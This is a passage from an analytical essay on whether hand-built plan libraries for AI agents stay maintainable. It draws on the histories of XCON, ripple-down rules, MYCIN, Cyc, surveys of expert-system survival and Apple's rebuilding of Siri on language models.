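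The parts caused less trouble, because Digital kept their descriptions in a database. McDermott counted 420 supported components in 1979, and Neumann gives about 20,000 parts for 1988, a 48-fold increase. The number of rules grew about eightfold over the same period. A plan library can likewise keep prices, deadlines and account limits in a table, so that changing one doesn't require a new plan.

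### RIME and the end of XCON

Digital developed RIME, a more structured rule language, to address the maintenance problem. Developers could group the rules for one subtask into a "problem space" and give it a standard method, such as proposing possible operations, eliminating the unsuitable ones, applying one of the rest and evaluating the result. Templates limited the kinds of rules developers could write. In effect, RIME gave the rules some of the order that plans already have.

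Soloway and colleagues assessed the potential of this design in 1987, while Digital was still using it to write XCON's successor, which was too early to show whether the design reduced maintenance costs. The rewrite does show that Digital thought the old structure was costly enough to justify rebuilding a system that performed satisfactorily.

*A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes PROSE, AT&T's system for configuring telephone switching equipment. Some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as Digital's, at close to 40 to 50 percent a year. But PROSE stored its product knowledge as descriptions of valid configurations, separate from the procedure for building them. The software flagged many contradictions automatically, and product experts could read the descriptions well enough to correct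 them in review meetings. Wright and colleagues found that this design let them add knowledge quickly and made maintenance cleaner.

They had built PROSE themselves and do not report hours of upkeep, but the comparison still suggests that a high rate of change need not lead to XCON's problems. Frequent change does impose a schedule, though. The main difficulty for AT&T's engineers was that they had no control over when products changed, and a configurator that could not handle a new product was of little use for selling it.

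XCON's last years are poorly documented. In 1989, members of Digital's team were still publishing in *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* the lessons of a decade of work on these systems. *The Beginning of the End*, a chapter from a history of Digital, recounts that the company had two unprofitable years in 1991 and 1992, its founder Ken Olsen resigned, and his successor spent six years selling off parts of it. Compaq bought what was left in 1998. It is unclear when XCON was switched off or whether maintenance costs played any part. The system may have lost its purpose when the product lines it configured ended. Its disappearance is therefore weak evidence that operators stop paying for upkeep, and stronger evidence would have to come from other expert systems.

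### Ripple-down rules

In Sydney, Paul Compton and colleagues faced a similar problem on a smaller scale. Their system GARVAN-ES1 had been interpreting about 6,000 thyroid tests a year since 1984. It had about 650 rules covering 60 diagnoses and had become difficult to maintain. Compton and Jansen (1990), in *Diabetes expert systems*, argued that the trouble began because experts justify their decisions rather than report how they reached them, and the justification depends on the situation. For example, a doctor may say "because this hormone is high" to rule out one particular alternative. The reason is accurate and sufficient in that context, but as a general rule it will also apply to patients the doctor was not thinking about.

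Their solution, ripple-down rules, keeps each rule in the context in which the expert gave it. Gaines and Compton, in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*, explain the method using real thyroid cases:

1. Every case starts at a default rule, which concludes that the patient has no thyroid disorder. The program then tests the exceptions to this rule, following one branch when a rule's conditions are true and another when they are false. The last rule that was true gives the diagnosis.
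2. Case 41 arrives. It satisfies a rule for patients with low readings on two hormone measures, and then an exception to that rule for patients whose TSH, another hormone, is high. The program gives diagnosis 11, but the expert says that it should be 15.
3. The program shows the expert case 41 next to case 25, the only stored case that the faulty rule has diagnosed so far. It highlights the differences between them. One is that the patient in case 41 is recorded as sick and the patient in case 25 is not.
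4. The expert picks one or more of these differences as the condition for a new rule. Here it is "if the patient is sick, the diagnosis is 15".
5. The program attaches the new rule to the rule that erred, as an exception. Case 41 now gets diagnosis 15, and case 25 keeps diagnosis 11.

The repair is similar when the right exception is missing. Case 79 satisfied the rule about the two low readings but not its exception for high TSH, so the program gave it that rule's diagnosis, which was wrong. The expert compared it with the case stored under that rule and added another exception, which the program tests only when the one for high TSH does not apply.

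A new rule can therefore change the diagnosis only for cases that previously fell under one existing rule. The expert has to consider only those cases, whether the system has 50 rules or 5,000. Ripple-down rules can represent exactly what ordinary rules can, and their advantage comes only from limiting which cases a new rule affects. However, if two cases look identical in the data but need different diagnoses, the expert has to collect more data or record a new kind of information. Limiting each rule's reach can also lead to repetition, since an exception that is relevant in ten branches may have to be added ten times.

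Rebuilding GARVAN-ES1 in this form reduced it to about 550 simpler rules, so repetition was not a serious problem there. People could develop about ten rules an hour, up from about two a day, which is roughly a fortyfold increase over an eight-hour day. Some of this gain probably came from hindsight, since the rebuilders already knew what the system had to do. McDermott's rewrite of XCON had also cut a third of its rules without any such method.

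Menzies (1999), in *Knowledge maintenance*, notes that a knowledge base may never reach a final form even when its domain is stable, and cites Compton's thyroid project from the 1980s. There was always one more important addition to make because the maintainers kept encountering patients whose results they had not foreseen.

### 16,000 rules in 29 months

*Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* (Compton, Peters and colleagues, 2006) reports the most impressive figures for ripple-down rules, from a pathology laboratory that used commercial software of this kind to add comments to its reports. Over 29 months, its staff added over 16,000 rules, which took them 353 hours, or about 77 seconds a rule. People edited fewer than 1.5 percent of the reports, and the laboratory sent out over 80 percent without anyone checking them.

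The authors had a financial interest in the software, and their 353 hours include only the time people spent entering rules, not the time they spent deciding what a comment should say, noticing that a report was wrong or learning to use the system. The low rate of edits is also less reassuring than it looks, because nobody could correct an unread report before it went out. If the 1.5 percent refers to all reports and people read only a fifth of them, they may have edited up to 7.5 percent of those they read.

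The laboratory still verified its rules by hand, even though reports went out unchecked. Its staff wrote the rules and compared them with stored cases before the system could apply them. They stopped supervising individual reports, and a verified library is meant to make that supervision less necessary. The arrangement would become dilution if people also began approving new rules without looking at the cases. At an average of 77 seconds per rule, that could happen unnoticed.

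### What the same changes would cost at each speed

On XCON's 1987 figures, with half of 6,200 rules changing each year, maintainers would have to make 3,100 changes. At two a day, the old pace of GARVAN-ES1, these would take 1,550 working days, or a year's full-time work for about seven people. At 77 seconds each, they would take about 66 hours, which is less than two weeks for one person. This nearly 190-fold difference exaggerates the benefit of the method, since the pace of two a day probably included thinking and testing that the 77 seconds left out.

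Digital could not have cut XCON's maintenance to 66 hours just by switching methods. The thyroid system assigned a diagnosis to a finished set of test results, whereas XCON typically took about 1,000 steps to build a configuration, and each step affected what it could do next. A plan that acts on the world is more like XCON in this respect and raises further difficulties.

Stored cases are a good test of a diagnostic program because the patient's results stay the same whatever the program concludes. A refund plan's actions, however, affect what happens next, so if a new version contacts the bank before contacting the customer, last month's records cannot show how the bank would have replied. The operator needs a cautious trial or a simulator, which somebody also has to keep up to date.

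Ripple-down rules also contain fewer of a change's effects in a plan library. They can guarantee that a new exception changes which plan the agent selects in only one group of cases, but not that the plan's actions won't affect other plans. If the plan freezes a customer's account, every other plan that uses the account may fail. In a BDI agent, a new plan for "notify the customer" also becomes available to every existing plan with that subgoal, so a careful reviewer would want to recheck them all.

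The biggest obstacle is how maintainers learn about gaps. The laboratory added rules when somebody saw an unsatisfactory report, and McDermott thought experts could supply much of their knowledge only after seeing the program's mistakes. That works if the mistakes are visible and do little harm. A doctor can question an odd comment on a blood test, but the shop may never recover a payment to the wrong person. An operator in that position has to look for errors before the plan runs, so each check will take much longer than 77 seconds.

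A more realistic figure might be an hour per change, about the time XCON's experts needed to check one order once they had some practice. The 3,100 changes would then take 3,100 hours, or nearly two person-years. The shop with forty refund plans, half of which change each year, would need 20 hours a year. At a slower rate of two changes a day, it would still need only ten days. Small libraries take little work to maintain by any of these methods, so capability pressure from upkeep should be weak there.

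### Size, structure and rate of change

A simple formula separates the possible causes of high upkeep. Suppose a library has *N* plans and a share *r* of them changes each year. Each change takes *w* hours to write and check, and it obliges somebody to recheck *k* other plans for *v* hours each. The yearly cost in hours is then

*C* = *N* × *r* × (*w* + *k* × *v*).

A hypothetical library has 40 plans, and half of them change every year. Each change takes an hour, plus half an hour to recheck each of two other plans, so maintenance takes 40 hours a year. If the library grows to 4,000 plans and each change still affects only two others, maintenance takes 4,000 hours, or a little over two person-years, which is the same time per plan. But if the number of affected plans grows in proportion to the library, from two to 200, maintenance takes 202,000 hours, or about 115 person-years. No operator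 would do all that rechecking. Reviewers would skip most of it, which is one way for dilution to begin.

Size alone therefore raises the total maintenance cost but not the cost per plan. Structure determines whether size becomes a serious problem, and it is the factor operators can control most. The rate of change multiplies the effects of both, and depends mostly on products, laws and customers. XCON did badly on all three factors, with thousands of rules, hidden connections between them and a product range that kept changing.

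Premise 2 is true of the total maintenance cost of nearly every library. The stronger claim that each plan becomes more expensive to maintain as the library grows is plausible for XCON, but it need not hold for a library whose authors limit how plans affect each other. The operators most exposed to rising maintenance costs have thousands of plans for fast-changing tasks, with actions that are too risky to correct after the fact. A language model could draft their changes in seconds, but drafting is only part of *w*, and they would still have to do the rechecking.

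## What happens to a library at the edge of its coverage

According to premise 1, some requests will always fall outside the stored plans, even if the library costs little to maintain. How much this hurts an operator depends on what the agent does with those requests. It may stop and call a person, or it may run an unsuitable plan and record it as a success.

People use the word *brittleness* for two faults that can occur separately. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) called expert systems brittle because they were difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers had planned, and because they usually gave no sign that a case lay outside it. To separate the two faults, suppose an agent completes a share *p* of the tasks its library was written for, and a share *q* of tasks that differ slightly from those. Its brittleness is the drop, *p* − *q*. It either refuses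 the remaining unfamiliar tasks or does something wrong. If an agent drops from 95 percent to 10 percent, refusing the remaining tasks would be a nuisance to its operator, but running the nearest plan instead could ruin them.

### No match, wrong match, changed world

MYCIN, a medical expert system from the 1970s, advised doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. When used as intended, it scored better than practising doctors and about as well as specialists. But McCarthy's account of it includes an example of each way a library can fail at its edge.

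Sometimes no plan matches. If a doctor typed in a bacterium that MYCIN's rules did not include, the program returned "unrecognized response". That was unhelpful, but the doctor knew at once to look elsewhere. A BDI agent's goal fails just as visibly when no stored plan fits, and the operator can count these failures in a log.

A wrong match is much harder to see. When MYCIN was told that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before that without treatment for the diarrhoea. Nothing in the output distinguished this advice from good advice. Bobrow and colleagues noted that the rules in systems like MYCIN often did not specify the limits of the knowledge they contained. McCarthy assumed that a doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea, but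 when an agent carries out its own plans, nobody with that knowledge reads them first.

Language models probably make wrong matches more common. A BDI agent tests whether a plan's context condition holds, whereas the online shop's agent uses a model to read an email and pick one of forty refund plans. Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and scalded someone. The plan for damaged goods covers only the cracked kettle, so the agent refunds it and nobody looks at the injury. The agent logs this as a match, so the share of requests matching some plan will tend to overstate the library's real coverage.

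A plan can also be right when somebody checks it and fail later because the world has changed. Doctors didn't understand Legionnaires' disease until after MYCIN was finished. A doctor who entered the new bacterium would have got the visible refusal, but one who did not suspect it would have got advice chosen from the older possibilities. At Xerox, engineers spent three months on DARN, a prototype for diagnosing faults in a disk unit that was taking up 30 to 50 percent of the repair group's resources. When they resumed work after a three-month pause, the company had replaced the disk with one that had a single circuit board, which technicians could just swap, so the knowledge base was worthless.

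That change was obvious because the disk itself had gone. Changes that don't cause a visible failure are more dangerous. If a payment provider alters its "refund" command so that it only files a request for approval, the shop's plan still runs to its last step and records a success, even though the customer has received no money.

### How far more plans extend coverage

Suppose again that the frequency of each kind of task is inversely proportional to its rank, this time with *N* kinds in all. Suppose also that each kind needs one plan and that people write plans for the commonest kinds first. A library of *n* plans then covers a share

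*H*(*n*) / *H*(*N*), where *H*(*m*) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*.

For large *m*, *H*(*m*) is roughly ln *m* + 0.58. With 100,000 kinds of task, *H*(*N*) is about 12.09 and *H*(100) is about 5.19, so 100 plans cover 5.19/12.09, or about 43 percent. Each tenfold increase in the library's size adds ln 10, or about 2.30, to the top of that fraction, which raises coverage by about 19 percentage points.

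| Kinds of task | 100 plans | 1,000 plans | 10,000 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 69% | 100% | – |
| 10,000 | 53% | 76% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 43% | 62% | 81% |
| 1,000,000 | 36% | 52% | 68% |

With 100,000 kinds of task, the operator has to write 900 plans to gain 19 percentage points of coverage and another 9,000 to gain the next 19. At 1,000 tasks a day, the hundredth plan runs about six times a week and the ten-thousandth about three times a year. Bobrow and colleagues warned that builders cannot easily get test cases for problems that occur only once every six months. Tasks rarer than that make up about 16 percent of the work in this example, so the plans the library still lacks would be the hardest to verify by hand.

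Coverage is much higher when the range of tasks is narrower. If the shop accepts only refund requests, and these come in 200 kinds, its forty plans cover 73 percent of requests and a hundred would cover 88 percent. Coverage depends even more on how quickly a task's frequency falls with its rank. If frequency is inversely proportional to rank to the power of 1.5, 100 plans cover 93 percent of tasks drawn from the same 100,000 kinds, but if the power is 0.8, they cover only 18 percent.

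Real use of language models gives a rough check on the assumption. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) found over 3,000 distinct work tasks in conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. For 3,000 tasks, the 1/rank rule predicts that the top ten would make up 34 percent of use and the most common nearly 12 percent. In November 2025, the figures were close to this among businesses that connected their own software to the model, at 32 percent and about 10 percent, but only 24 and 6 percent on Claude.ai. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that by February the top ten's share had fallen to 19 percent on Claude.ai, while the business figure was 33 percent.

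So the rule fits automated business use fairly well but is too optimistic for requests to a general assistant. Both comparisons overstate how much a plan library could cover, because the categories are very broad. The most common task in each group was "modifying software to correct errors", which no single plan could cover.

In some domains, users may never stop bringing new kinds of tasks. Search Engine Journal's *Google Revisits 15% Unseen Queries Statistic In Context Of AI Search* repeats Google's figure that 15 percent of the searches it receives are ones it has never seen before. Many of these must be new wordings of old questions, so the share of new tasks is presumably smaller. In a clearer case, Bobrow and colleagues were asked to consider an expert system for designing device controllers and rejected the project after finding that each controller had unique requirements.

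XCON is the best counterexample. It could handle nearly all VAX-11 orders because customers could order only parts from Digital's catalogue, and a few thousand rules could be combined to handle a vast number of different orders. A library of whole plans benefits less from combination, because freely combining parts of the plans would undo the verification, but plans with blanks to fill in recover some of that benefit.

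Premise 1 is therefore true for operators who let people ask for anything, as the makers of voice assistants did, but close to false for operators who control what people can ask for.

### Gaps inside a covered task

A library can hold a plan for a task and still lack one for a step within it. *Evaluating Coverage Based Intention Selection* (Waters, Padgham and Sardina, 2014) measures coverage as the share of possible situations, rather than of incoming tasks, in which some plan applies. In one of its examples, an agent has two plans for its goal, one for when a fact A is true and one for when it is false, so the goal itself is always covered. But the first plan has two subgoals, which the library covers in 50 and 87.5 percent of situations, and the second has one subgoal, which the library covers in 75 percent. If A is true half the time, the chance of having a plan at every level is 0.5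 × 0.5 × 0.875 + 0.5 × 0.75, or about 59 percent.

Such gaps often result from a reasonable assumption. An author whose plan sets up a condition for a later step assumes the condition will still hold when that step runs, and so writes no plan for when it doesn't. For example, the shop's agent reserves a replacement kettle, cancels the customer's refund and then ships the kettle. If warehouse staff release the reservation before the kettle ships, the agent has no plan for an item that is out of stock. The failure is visible, but by then the refund has been cancelled and the customer has no kettle.

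Waters and colleagues think that in most realistic settings nobody can write a plan for every situation, but they found that an agent can complete many more tasks with the same library by choosing carefully which to work on next. In their simulations, each agent worked on several tasks at once in a changing environment, with large gaps in its library. Agents that prioritized tasks with a currently applicable plan, and among those the tasks with the least coverage, completed about 60 percentage points more of their tasks than agents that took tasks in turn or in order of arrival. Most of the improvement came from checking whether the next step had an applicable plan. An operator can add that check without writing or verifying more plans, but it helps only if tasks without an applicable plan can wait.

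### Cyc and general knowledge

McCarthy wanted to fix brittleness by giving programs common sense, and Doug Lenat spent four decades trying to supply it. He started the Cyc project in 1984 to write down everyday knowledge by hand, so that specialised programs could fall back on it. Compton, Preston and colleagues, in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, mention the classic and possibly apocryphal case of an expert system that concludes from laboratory results that a man is pregnant, because it lacks the general rule that only women become pregnant.

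Lenat and Marcus (2023) explain in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* how Cyc's staff found such rules. They read random pieces of text and looked for what each writer assumed readers would know. For example, readers of a sentence about leading a horse into a barn while its head was wet rely on knowing that horses have heads and barns do not. The staff then generalised each fact as far as it remained true by default, in this case perhaps to all animals, and checked it by hand before adding it.

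In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work, and probably twice that. By 2023 it had taken 2,000 person-years, and its staff had written tens of millions of assertions. Rules and assertions may not be quite the same unit, but Lenat seems to have estimated the effort well while greatly underestimating how much there was to write down. Larger teams generally got less done in total than smaller ones.

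Using all this knowledge was also difficult. Cyc had a general theorem prover that could in principle work on any problem, but it was so slow that more than a million queries in a row timed out. The team switched it off around 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster. Cyc relied on over 1,100 specialised reasoners, including one that balances chemical equations. When Cyc was too slow in a new application, the team asked human experts how they took shortcuts and often wrote another reasoner. At the edge of its abilities, Cyc still needed people to make specific additions by hand, work that its general knowledge was supposed to reduce.

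MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that the people behind Cyc considered it ready for practical use after 31 years. Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, estimates that it cost $200 million and calls it a failure, because Lenat had predicted that Cyc would start to learn by reading once it knew enough, and that never happened. Lenat, who founded the project, and Marcus were far more positive, and stressed that Cyc could show every step of its reasoning. But even they thought that a trustworthy general AI would have to combine this approach with language models.

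An operator can now get much of this everyday knowledge from a language model, although nobody has checked it by hand. The operator could let the model veto doubtful matches, such as a refund plan chosen for a complaint about a kettle that scalded someone, without letting it write plans.

### Warnings about unfamiliar cases

Common sense does not prevent mistakes inside a specialism, where an expert system can fail on a patient whose combination of results its builders never considered. Compton and colleagues therefore tried to make a system warn people when a case was unlike those it had handled before. Their method, published in 1996, builds on ripple-down rules. For every route through the rules, the program stores the values that have occurred for each item of data, or the range if the item is a number. A new case that follows the same route but has a value outside that record triggers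 a warning. If an expert accepts the program's conclusion, the program adds the value to the record; otherwise it gets a new rule with its own record.

One test used 21,822 thyroid cases, with a program standing in for the expert. The system started with an empty rule base, and the program corrected only the errors that triggered warnings. The system was wrong on 2.8 percent of cases and flagged 86 percent of those errors, missing about four per 1,000 cases. It also gave false alarms on about 15 percent of cases, so a reviewer would have to read about seven flagged cases to find one error. That is tolerable, though a tired reviewer might start approving flagged cases without checking them. In an earlier trial with a human expert, the method caught every error but gave false alarms on some 40 percent of cases.

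Nearly all the missed errors that the researchers examined involved patients whose results were almost normal. Several readings were slightly off, but each was within the range the program had seen before, and only the combination was unusual. The method did even worse on tic-tac-toe positions, missing 28 percent of errors, because a single square means little without the others. Checking pairs of values would catch more of these cases, but Compton and colleagues expected it to raise more false alarms too.

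A payment agent would have the same weakness. A fraudulent transfer can have an ordinary amount, country and time of day, and be suspicious only because the three have never occurred together. The record also has to be specific. When the researchers kept one record per diagnosis instead of one per route, the share of errors missed rose from 8 to 52 percent in runs where they corrected every error. This suggests that a broad plan for many kinds of request would give few useful warnings. A familiar refund request also triggers no warning if the change is in the payment provider.

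### When a refusal is the right result

An operator can reasonably regard brittleness, the sharp drop in performance outside the library, as a merit. A doctor treating cholera is better off with "unrecognized response" than with a prescription for tetracycline, and a bank would rather have its agent stop than improvise a transfer. This argument holds as long as the agent refuses instead of matching the situation to the wrong plan, and refuses before it has started to act. A program that stopped halfway through the shuttle leak procedure, for example, could have caused a catastrophe. An operator who relies on refusals therefore needs a checked way to exit every plan at each point where the agent might halt.

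When a case falls outside the library, a person also has to take over in time. Bobrow and colleagues cite the established protocol doctors have for referring patients whose cases reach the limits of their expertise. They also report that Digital's technical editors were more satisfied once XCON handled the repetitive orders and left them the interesting ones. But those editors had learned their job on routine orders. New staff who see only the exceptions will find it harder to develop the same judgement, and they may take over a case halfway through without knowing what the agent has already done.

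When the agent refuses a request, the user at best has to wait, and the operator has to pay someone to handle it. With 1,000 requests a day and 62 percent coverage, people have to handle 380 of them. At ten minutes each, that is about eight full-time jobs. Raising coverage to 81 percent would save only four of those jobs and would require 9,000 more plans.

An easier way to reduce refusals is to loosen the conditions under which existing plans apply, so that more requests match a plan. This requires neither new plans nor a model that can write them, and it raises measured coverage immediately. But if nobody rechecks the plans under the looser conditions, it also dilutes the library. Some requests that would have been refused, and shown up in the staffing bill, are instead matched to the wrong plan without managers noticing.

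## Which hand-built systems were abandoned, which survived and which were replaced

Premise 3 is that operators eventually stop paying for a library's upkeep. Expert systems provide a rough base rate. Of the commercial systems that one researcher traced from a 1987 catalogue, about a third were still thriving five years later, and most had gone out of use. More often than not, the main reason was something other than cost, such as the people who understood the rules leaving, users never accepting the system, or the company turning to something else. None of these systems competed with anything like today's language models, but Apple's Siri did, and Apple rebuilt it.

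### Gill's survey

*Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) followed up the first wave of commercial expert systems, which companies built in the early and mid-1980s. Gill used a telephone survey to gather detailed information on an important subset of the commercial applications listed in a 1987 catalogue. Between 1987 and 1992, most of the systems fell into disuse or were abandoned, but about a third continued to thrive.

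If the yearly rate of loss was constant, about 20 percent of the remaining systems disappeared each year, since 0.8⁵ is about 0.33. At that rate, half would be gone after just over three years and 11 percent would be left after ten. The actual share left after ten years was probably higher, because systems that last five years are likely to be sturdier than average.

The sample is biased in both directions. People had reported the catalogued systems as successes, so including early failures would have lowered the survival rate. But Gill also notes that many well-publicised applications were pure hype, and the disappearance of a system that never worked is little evidence about upkeep. The lack of a comparison with ordinary software is a more serious gap. Companies also retire payroll programs and stock databases, and it is hard to say whether hand-written rules were unusually short-lived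 unless we know how many of those lasted from 1987 to 1992.

Published accounts are much more positive. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 expert systems in use and called them indispensable. But it surveyed publications, and companies that write about a new system seldom write again when they stop using it.

### Why owners gave up working systems

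Gill found that many systems were short-lived because of what seemed to be mainly managerial problems, not technical or economic failure. Users did not accept the system, the company could not keep its developers, the handover from development to maintenance went badly, or the organisation's priorities changed.

XCON had one of the best-documented maintenance problems of any expert system, yet Digital kept paying for it, which is evidence against the idea that companies abandon rule bases once upkeep becomes too expensive. High maintenance costs are also normal for software. Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2003), in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, cite an estimate that maintenance accounts for 70 percent of a program's lifetime cost, and they suspect the share is even higher for rule bases. Companies evidently tolerate large maintenance bills for software they need.

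The causes Gill identified still predict decay, even when upkeep is cheap. A company can easily afford 20 hours of maintenance a year but have nobody who knows how to do it. Suppose a library depends on one employee who has a 20 percent chance of leaving each year, and nobody takes over the work. The chance that the library still has a maintainer after five years is 33 percent, which happens to equal Gill's survival rate. If two employees know the library and the company replaces either of them within a year, the library loses its maintainers only when both leave in the same year. The chance of that is 4 percent a year, so the library has an 82 percent chance of lasting five years.

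Small libraries can easily go unmaintained, even though they need little upkeep. The online shop's forty refund plans are probably a side task for whoever wrote them, so when that person leaves, no manager will notice that the job is unfilled. Users of an unmaintained expert system could see its advice getting worse and stop asking for it, but an agent keeps paying refunds under last year's rules until customers or accountants complain. By then, the quickest fix may be to let a language model handle the requests.

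Some evidence suggests that money was also a cause. Nurminen and colleagues summarise a 1996 case study of one company, by Millett and Powell, which found that the main causes of failure were poor project control, too few resources for maintenance, and financial constraints. The two accounts may partly describe the same events. A manager who has lost interest in a system might cut its maintenance budget, and a researcher who asks about it a few years later could be given either reason.

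The kinds of causes Gill identified also recur in newer systems, so they are not peculiar to hand-written rules. In *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of AI systems that organisations abandoned or decided not to develop, the most frequent factors were organisational dynamics, difficulties in the development lifecycle and limited resources, usually several at once. In one case, an Italian audit report described a system as bombastic, redundant and not designed for maintenance. Nobody could evaluate it, and its owner abandoned it. An operator who replaces a plan library with a language-model agent will also need people who understand the replacement, and can lose those people in the same way.

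Good performance did not guarantee survival either. *Death of an expert system* (Vedder, Van Dyke and Prybutok, 2002) describes a group of employees who developed packaging with the help of an expert system. The system worked so well that they stopped meeting to develop the packaging and met only to approve its solution. Later they stopped using it and returned to their old practices, even though its benefits were clear.

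In that case people took the work back, and in 1992 there was usually little else that could do it. Gill's figures are therefore relevant to premise 3 but hardly to premise 4.

### How PEIRS lost its connection

PEIRS added comments to laboratory results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, a doctor training in chemical pathology built its rule base of about 2,000 rules, only about 200 of which existed when the system went into routine use. PEIRS wrote comments for about 100 of the roughly 500 reports the laboratory issued each day, and a pathologist then checked the comments. Before PEIRS, the only automatic comments were very generic, such as a note that a result was outside the normal range.

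PEIRS went out of use when the hospital installed a new information system that could not send cases to it and receive its comments. Its rules were apparently still good, and some of the people behind PEIRS later founded a company that sold the same method to other laboratories.

A plan library depends even more on connections of this kind, because its plans work by calling other systems. If the online shop moves to a new payment provider, somebody has to rewrite and recheck every plan that makes a payment, and a manager may well ask then whether the library is worth keeping. In 1995 the alternative was for pathologists to write the comments themselves or pick them from a list. A shop today could connect a language model to the new provider's tools and let it work out the steps. An operator is therefore most likely to stop maintaining the old plans when trying a model is easiest, which means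 premises 3 and 4 are not independent.

### Eight expert systems from Nokia

Nurminen and colleagues, who had worked on expert systems at Nokia's research centre since the 1980s, looked back at eight of the most influential ones. All eight had been used in industry, and their developers considered them successful.

| System | Task | First version | Status in about 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICAD | Designing boiler plants and other complex structures | 1986 | On sale from a separate company |
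| MATIAS | Assessing farm loans at a Finnish bank | 1986 | Probably still in use |
| RFT | Designing radio circuits | 1987 | Only its graphical interface in use |
| Nokia Planner | Planning projects | 1987 | Probably still in use, after moving to a separate company |
| DMG | Diagnosing faults in radio links | 1988 | Ended in about 1992 |
| CabCon | Designing cables | 1989 | Ended in 1996 after mainly experimental use |
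| DXCON | Configuring telephone exchanges | 1990 | Ended in about 1997 |
| DXLib | Finding information in equipment manuals | 1990 | In use |

Five of the eight systems were still in use in some form after more than ten years, although Nurminen and colleagues put question marks against two of them. But a product can stay in use after its hand-written knowledge is abandoned. The RFT team collected design rules from experienced engineers so that less experienced ones could use them. They built a prototype fairly easily, then found the rules extremely difficult to keep up to date. Only the screen on which engineers drew their circuits lasted. Nokia Planner could schedule a project's tasks automatically, but most users preferred to move the tasks around themselves. In almost all of the eight systems, the developers cut back the advanced AI, and conventional software became more prominent.

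By a stricter count, perhaps three of the eight still relied heavily on knowledge written down by experts: NICAD, DXLib and MATIAS. That share is close to Gill's one-third, over a longer period but in a group chosen for its success. Surveys of this kind may also miss cases where a system survives but its hand-written rules do not. A telephone survey in 2002 could have recorded RFT as still running, although the engineers' rules had gone.

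Three of the systems fell out of use. DXCON configured several hundred telephone exchanges, but its use stopped when Nokia's business in fixed exchanges shrank. CabCon ended partly because customers needed more kinds of cable than its rules could produce. It also lacked a graphical interface, so engineers found it clumsy to correct the designs it got wrong. Nurminen and colleagues don't say why DMG ended.

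It is harder to say why the others survived, but a move to an independent company separates the eight systems fairly well. NICAD, RFT and Nokia Planner all moved to independent companies that depended on the software for their income, and all three were still in use in some form. Three of the other five had ended. Size, repetitive work and a stable environment can't explain the difference, because all eight were small projects for highly repetitive work and none had a stable environment. The causation could run the other way, since a system has to be doing well before anyone founds a company to sell it. But the pattern fits Gill's findings, because a company that sells a piece of software is much less likely to lose interest in it or let its last maintainer leave without a successor.

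Nurminen and colleagues emphasize the human expert most. Seven of their eight systems supported experts rather than replacing them. They argue that a system that produces rough drafts over a wide area can tolerate change because the expert handles whatever is new. A narrow system that works by itself may become useless when its field changes slightly.

That is discouraging for agents restricted to plan libraries, which usually act without an expert operating them. The closest case among the eight is MATIAS, which had a few thousand if-then rules about farm loans and state subsidies. Bank branch staff relied on its results more or less blindly. Its rules were hard to verify and maintain, but the bank was apparently still using it after about fifteen years.

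One possible explanation is that most of the knowledge MATIAS needed was already written down in loan policies and regulations. Nurminen and colleagues warn that a rule base can become inconsistent when a second expert takes over from the first. A new maintainer of MATIAS could at least compare its rules with the documents. The online shop's refund plans have the same advantage if they follow a written returns policy, but a plan that relies on one employee's skill at calming angry customers may not survive that employee's departure.

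### Apple's replacement of Siri

Voice assistants are a better test of premise 4, because they were already in use when language models arrived. MacStories' *The New York Times Declares that Voice Assistants Have Lost* quotes the newspaper describing Siri, Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant as "command-and-control systems". They understood a finite list of questions and requests, such as turning on the bedroom lights, and said they could not help with anything else. In effect, each had a curated library of responses.

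Siri's library was slow to change. John Burkey, an engineer Apple had asked to improve Siri in 2014, told the New York Times that Siri's database held a gigantic list of words in nearly two dozen languages. Even adding some new phrases meant rebuilding the whole database, which could take up to six weeks, according to the newspaper's 2023 report as carried by Firstpost. More complex features could take nearly a year.

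*The Information*, a Pixel Envy blog post about the assistant's troubles, points out that these figures come from a single former employee. Burkey left Apple in 2016, so the figures may not describe later versions. If they are roughly right, Apple put up with very slow updates for years, and that alone did not make it give up the hand-built design.

A rival design probably led Apple to replace the original Siri. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in 2024 Apple promised a much better Siri, which was then delayed (Fortune, 2026). Mike Rockwell, who took over Siri in 2025, later said that Apple had built a working version on top of the original Siri that could call other software tools. The team felt that it did not deliver the experience they wanted, so they dropped it and rebuilt Siri from the ground up on new models, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple explains why Siri's major iOS 27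 overhaul took so long*.

That decision is unusually direct evidence of capability pressure. Apple had a working compromise that kept the old system, but rejected it because a fuller replacement could do more. Rockwell did not mention the cost of maintaining the database. However, Rockwell was explaining an embarrassing delay to journalists, which was a reason to cite ambition over less flattering causes.

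Apple announced its new assistant, Siri AI, in June 2026 and released it to the public on 14 September. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) reported that Apple had used Google's Gemini models to train it and that it could answer complex questions in early tests. It was available in more languages by late October, according to Apple's news list (2026). Amazon has also moved Alexa to language models with Alexa+, which it introduced in 2025.

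Siri still relies partly on hand-written code. Apple (2026) describes a "system orchestrator" that draws on an index of the user's data and on an "App Toolbox". Programmers presumably wrote and tested the code for the actions available in each app, but the assistant no longer depends on a finite list to get from a request to an action. If the model can also chain those actions freely, Siri has moved from something like a plan library to free composition, and nobody has checked every sequence it might produce.

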